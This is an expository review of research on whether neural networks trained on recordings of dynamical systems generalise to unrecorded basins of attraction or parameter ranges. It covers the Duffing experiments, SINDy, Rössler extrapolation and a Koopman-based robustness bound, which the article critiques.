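Göring and colleagues study models that learn to generate a system's behaviour from recordings of it. They define the system's domains as its basins of attraction, so a model generalises out of domain if it is trained on trajectories from some basins and also behaves correctly when started in the others. If the system has only one attractor, nearly every starting point leads to the same long-term behaviour. One long recording can then be enough for training, and existing methods do well even when the attractor is chaotic. Systems with several attractors are a harder test, and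 researchers have mostly avoided them. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and found only three uses of such systems as benchmarks.

A model's error is measured in two ways, each over a grid of starting states. The statistical error compares how much time the model and the true system spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting states that lead the model to the wrong kind of long-term behaviour. The behaviour counts as correct if its Lyapunov exponents have the right signs, the largest exponent is within 25% of the true value, and the model's attractor lies close to the true one. If a model lacks one of the true system's attractors, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

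The one-unit memory shows why data from a single basin can't settle what happens in another. Suppose it is the system to imitate, at zero input, and all the recordings start from positive states. Three different update maps fit them perfectly (abs is the absolute value):

| Update map | End state from 0.5 | End state from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(2h) | +0.96 | −0.96 |
| tanh(2 abs(h)) | +0.96 | +0.96 |
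| tanh(2 ReLU(h)) | +0.96 | 0 |

The maps are identical for every positive h, so no amount of data with positive h can distinguish them. On a grid that covers both basins equally, the second and third maps have a topological error of 50%.

Göring and colleagues prove a general version for systems that move in continuous time. Let f be the true vector field, which gives the direction and speed of motion at every state. Choose a small region in the unrecorded basin, away from its attractor. Let Λ be a smooth function that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it, and let s be another vector field with an attracting fixed point inside the region. Then define

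g = (1 − Λ) f + Λ s

Λ is zero in the recorded basin, so the model g equals the true system f there and fits every possible recording from that basin. In the other basin, g has an attractor that f lacks. This false attractor can be in infinitely many places, so infinitely many models fit the data perfectly but are wrong in the other basin.

The theorem assumes a class of models that can represent every smooth vector field, which no network of fixed size can do. It also guarantees only that the error in the other basin isn't zero, and a false attractor with a tiny basin would do little harm. Most importantly, the theorem covers only what the data determine, so it doesn't predict which of the many models that fit the data will result from training.

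Stronger assumptions about the equations can remove the ambiguity. A method called SINDy starts from a list of candidate terms, such as x, y, x² and x³, and looks for a small combination that fits the data. Göring and colleagues prove that if the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory usually determines the equations everywhere, including in basins it never entered. This fails when the trajectory lies on a curve that the candidate terms can describe. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, the expression x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so adding a multiple of it to the equations doesn't affect the fit but changes the motion off the circle.

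### Three kinds of model, one missing attractor

The main experiment uses the Duffing system:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The system behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, depending on its starting position and velocity. Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model on four trajectories from one valley: a piecewise-linear recurrent network, a reservoir computer (a random recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights) and a neural ODE, which uses an ordinary network as the vector field. They trained each kind 50 times and tested it from 100 starting states covering both valleys.

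The models reproduced the valley they were trained on, but none of the three kinds properly generalised to the other valley. A common failure in such models is that trajectories from the basin missing from the training data run to the attractor the model has already learned. The recurrent network's errors stayed high however much data it received from the same valley. All three kinds learned both valleys when the data came from both, so they could represent the whole system. A system with two separate chaotic attractors gave similar results, except that many runs of the neural ODE diverged.

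SINDy recovered both Duffing valleys from data in one of them when its list included the cubic term, and failed without that term.

The Duffing equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so one valley is a mirror image of the other. A model with this symmetry built in would learn the second valley by learning the first. None of the three networks has this symmetry built in, because all of them contain constant terms. As with SINDy's list, someone must supply the symmetry separately from the data, and it would be wrong for a system whose valleys differ.

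### Why training misses the other attractor

Many networks fit the recorded valley, including some with a correct second valley, but training doesn't find those, partly because of the initial weights. With the small initial weights that researchers normally use, every piecewise-linear network that Göring and colleagues examined had a single fixed point before training. Larger weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train. Small initial weights had helped van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks with longer sequences, so the same choice can help with one kind of unfamiliar input and hurt with another.

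The training process mattered more. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both valleys and retrained them on data from only one. The error in the other valley rose about 20-fold, while the error in the retained valley stayed largely the same. Retraining therefore removed a correct attractor that the networks already had.

The curvature of the loss helps to explain this. When a typical network was trained on data from both valleys, its loss curved upwards in 172 of about 500 independent directions in weight space and was flat in 182. With data from one valley, the loss curved upwards in 103 directions and was flat in 311. The weights can drift in flat directions without worsening the fit, and the second attractor can disappear as they drift.

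The networks that generalised were also at narrower minima of the loss than those that didn't, and gradient descent tends to converge to wide minima.

### Measuring the network itself

The training data, training error and architecture therefore don't determine how a network behaves in a region the data never visited. Networks that match on all three can have different attractors there. Experience with a training method can suggest a likely outcome, such as a missing basin, but one has to examine the trained network to find out whether it happened.

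Running a Duffing network from a grid of 100 starting states is an easy way to check whether it has a second attractor. In a piecewise-linear network, one could also use the exact search of Eisenmann and colleagues to look for fixed points and cycles in regions that no recording reached.

The description "this network simulates the Duffing system" resembles a program description, since it replaces hundreds of weights with two short equations. It predicts the network's behavior very well in the recorded valley but incorrectly in the other, where the network's own attractors give the correct prediction. Those attractors describe only the network, however. To learn whether the real system has a second valley, one needs data from it or reliable knowledge of its equations.

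### Extrapolating a parameter

Networks have had more success when the new regime lies further along a parameter that varied during training. Cestnik and Abel demonstrated this with the Rössler system, three equations whose behaviour ranges from simple oscillation to chaos as a constant b changes:

dx/dt = −y − z

dy/dt = x + 0.2y

dz/dt = b + z(x − 5.7) + p(t)

They set b to zero and supplied a fluctuating input p(t), which plays the same role. An LSTM with 32 units received the latest 36 values of x and p, but never y or z, and had to predict the next x.

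For the bifurcation diagram, the network was trained on 10,000 oscillations, with p usually between about 0.2 and 1.4, and then run with p held constant at a series of values. Within the trained range, its diagram closely matched the true one, including the period doublings and the chaos. Holding p constant was already a mild extrapolation, because during training p was never constant and changed substantially within about one oscillation. The network's Lyapunov exponents were also compared with those of the true system across the same range.

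Cestnik and Abel then trained one network only on inputs below 0.5 and another only on those above 0.5, and tested both from 0 to 2. The network trained on low inputs produced a period-doubling bifurcation outside its training range, as the true system does, but at shifted parameter values. It also kept oscillating throughout the test range, up to four times its largest training input. The network trained on high inputs became chaotic at low inputs but did not reproduce the period-3 window, a range within the chaos where the true system repeats every three turns.

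The networks reproduced the broad sequence of regimes but got the details wrong. The low-input network correctly predicted that the oscillation would change its period, but gave the wrong critical value for the change. The study reports only one network for each half of the range, so it is unclear how often such extrapolation works. The design of the network also mattered, since GRUs of the same size performed poorly in the study's other tests on this system.

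In *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Infer Global Temporal Structure from Local Examples* (2021), Kim, Lu and colleagues trained a network on several shifted or transformed copies of trajectories from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Each copy was paired with a different value of a control signal. When they moved the control signal beyond the trained values, the network produced trajectories that were shifted or transformed further. It also learned to produce the behaviour on one side of a bifurcation from examples on the other side.

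These results are compatible with the theorem of Göring and colleagues. Infinitely many networks would fit the same examples but behave differently at new parameter values, so the data don't guarantee success here either. But the examples show how the motion changes with the parameter, and a network that varies smoothly with its input may continue that trend for some distance. Recordings from one Duffing valley contain no such trend leading to the other.

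### A worst-case bound from a linear model

Measuring a network in every new condition is impractical, so a bound that covers all shifts up to a given size would be useful. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) derive one in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* by replacing the trained network with a linear model.

The method relies on an idea called the Koopman operator, which follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. Take the nonlinear system

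x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t)²

and add a third variable u = x². Then u(t+1) = 0.81 u(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + u(t), so the three variables x, y and u follow exactly linear rules. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many added variables, so in practice researchers choose a finite set and accept an approximation.

Termehchi and colleagues add none. They record the hidden states s(t) of a trained LSTM and use least squares to fit

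s(t) ≈ A s(t−1) + B x(t)

which is ordinary linear regression. They describe the state's own coordinates as a rich enough set of functions, but those coordinates would give an exact linear model only if the network were itself linear. In the example above, using x and y alone would lose the squared term.

They then represent a shift in the data as a disturbance added to the inputs. Let α be a limit on its total size, defined as the square root of the sum of its squares over the sequence. The linear model has a worst-case gain γ, the largest factor by which it can amplify any such disturbance. With one unit, γ is |B| / (1 − |A|). The hidden state of the last layer can then move by at most γα, and the expected loss by at most

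L (β + G √(τ+1) γα)

β limits how much the shift changes the correct answers, τ+1 is the number of successive hidden states that the output function takes as input, G limits how fast the output can change, and L limits how fast the loss can change. A longer formula covers squared error, for which no fixed L exists.

The nine stated assumptions include a disturbance that is independent of the input, the same starting state with and without the shift, and a stable linear model. The proof also treats the linear model as exact, with no term for its error. This assumption is the most questionable one, and it isn't stated.

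The bound fails for the one-unit memory. A linear model fitted to small fluctuations around +0.958 has A = 0.17 and B = 0.083, so its gain is about 0.10. Three successive inputs of −1 have a total size of 1.73, so by the bound the state can move by at most 0.17. But the upper fixed point vanishes at an input of −1, so the three inputs flip the memory and the state ends up 1.9 away. A valid bound would need a limit on the linear model's error at the states the shift produces, and establishing that limit requires examining the network at those states.

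Termehchi and colleagues tested the bound on one task, forecasting a building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 96, using one year of hourly readings. The network was a two-layer LSTM with 128 units per layer and 512 state variables. They fitted the linear model to hidden states from the test period, then added three kinds of artificial disturbance to the same period, limiting the size of the disturbance at each hour to between 0.08 and 2.55 kW.

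The measured change in loss never exceeded the bound. It came closest when the disturbance was at its limit every hour, which is the case the calculation assumes. A competing bound, based on a measure of distance between probability distributions, became unusable above about 0.35 kW, whereas the new one remained finite at every disturbance size tested. But a stable linear model always gives a finite bound, even if the network no longer behaves linearly. The disturbances resembled sensor noise and faults, and the study doesn't report a test in which the network moved to a different attractor.

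The same linear model can also be used to make the network more robust without retraining it. Termehchi and colleagues add a feedback signal V s(t−1) to the input and choose the matrix V to minimize the worst-case gain. To keep the calculation manageable, they reduce the 512 state variables to the 50 combinations that the input can influence most. Over ten trials for each kind of disturbance, the feedback reduced the mean squared error by an average of 75% when the disturbance had a fixed size and 59% when its size varied at random.

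These gains are large for a network whose weights stay the same. Termehchi and colleagues measured them on the LSTM itself, so they don't depend on the bound being valid. They apply to disturbances that leave the correct forecast unchanged, such as sensor faults. If the building's consumption really changed, suppressing the new readings' effect could make the forecast worse. The feedback also acts when the inputs are normal, and the reported gains don't measure how much it reduces accuracy then.
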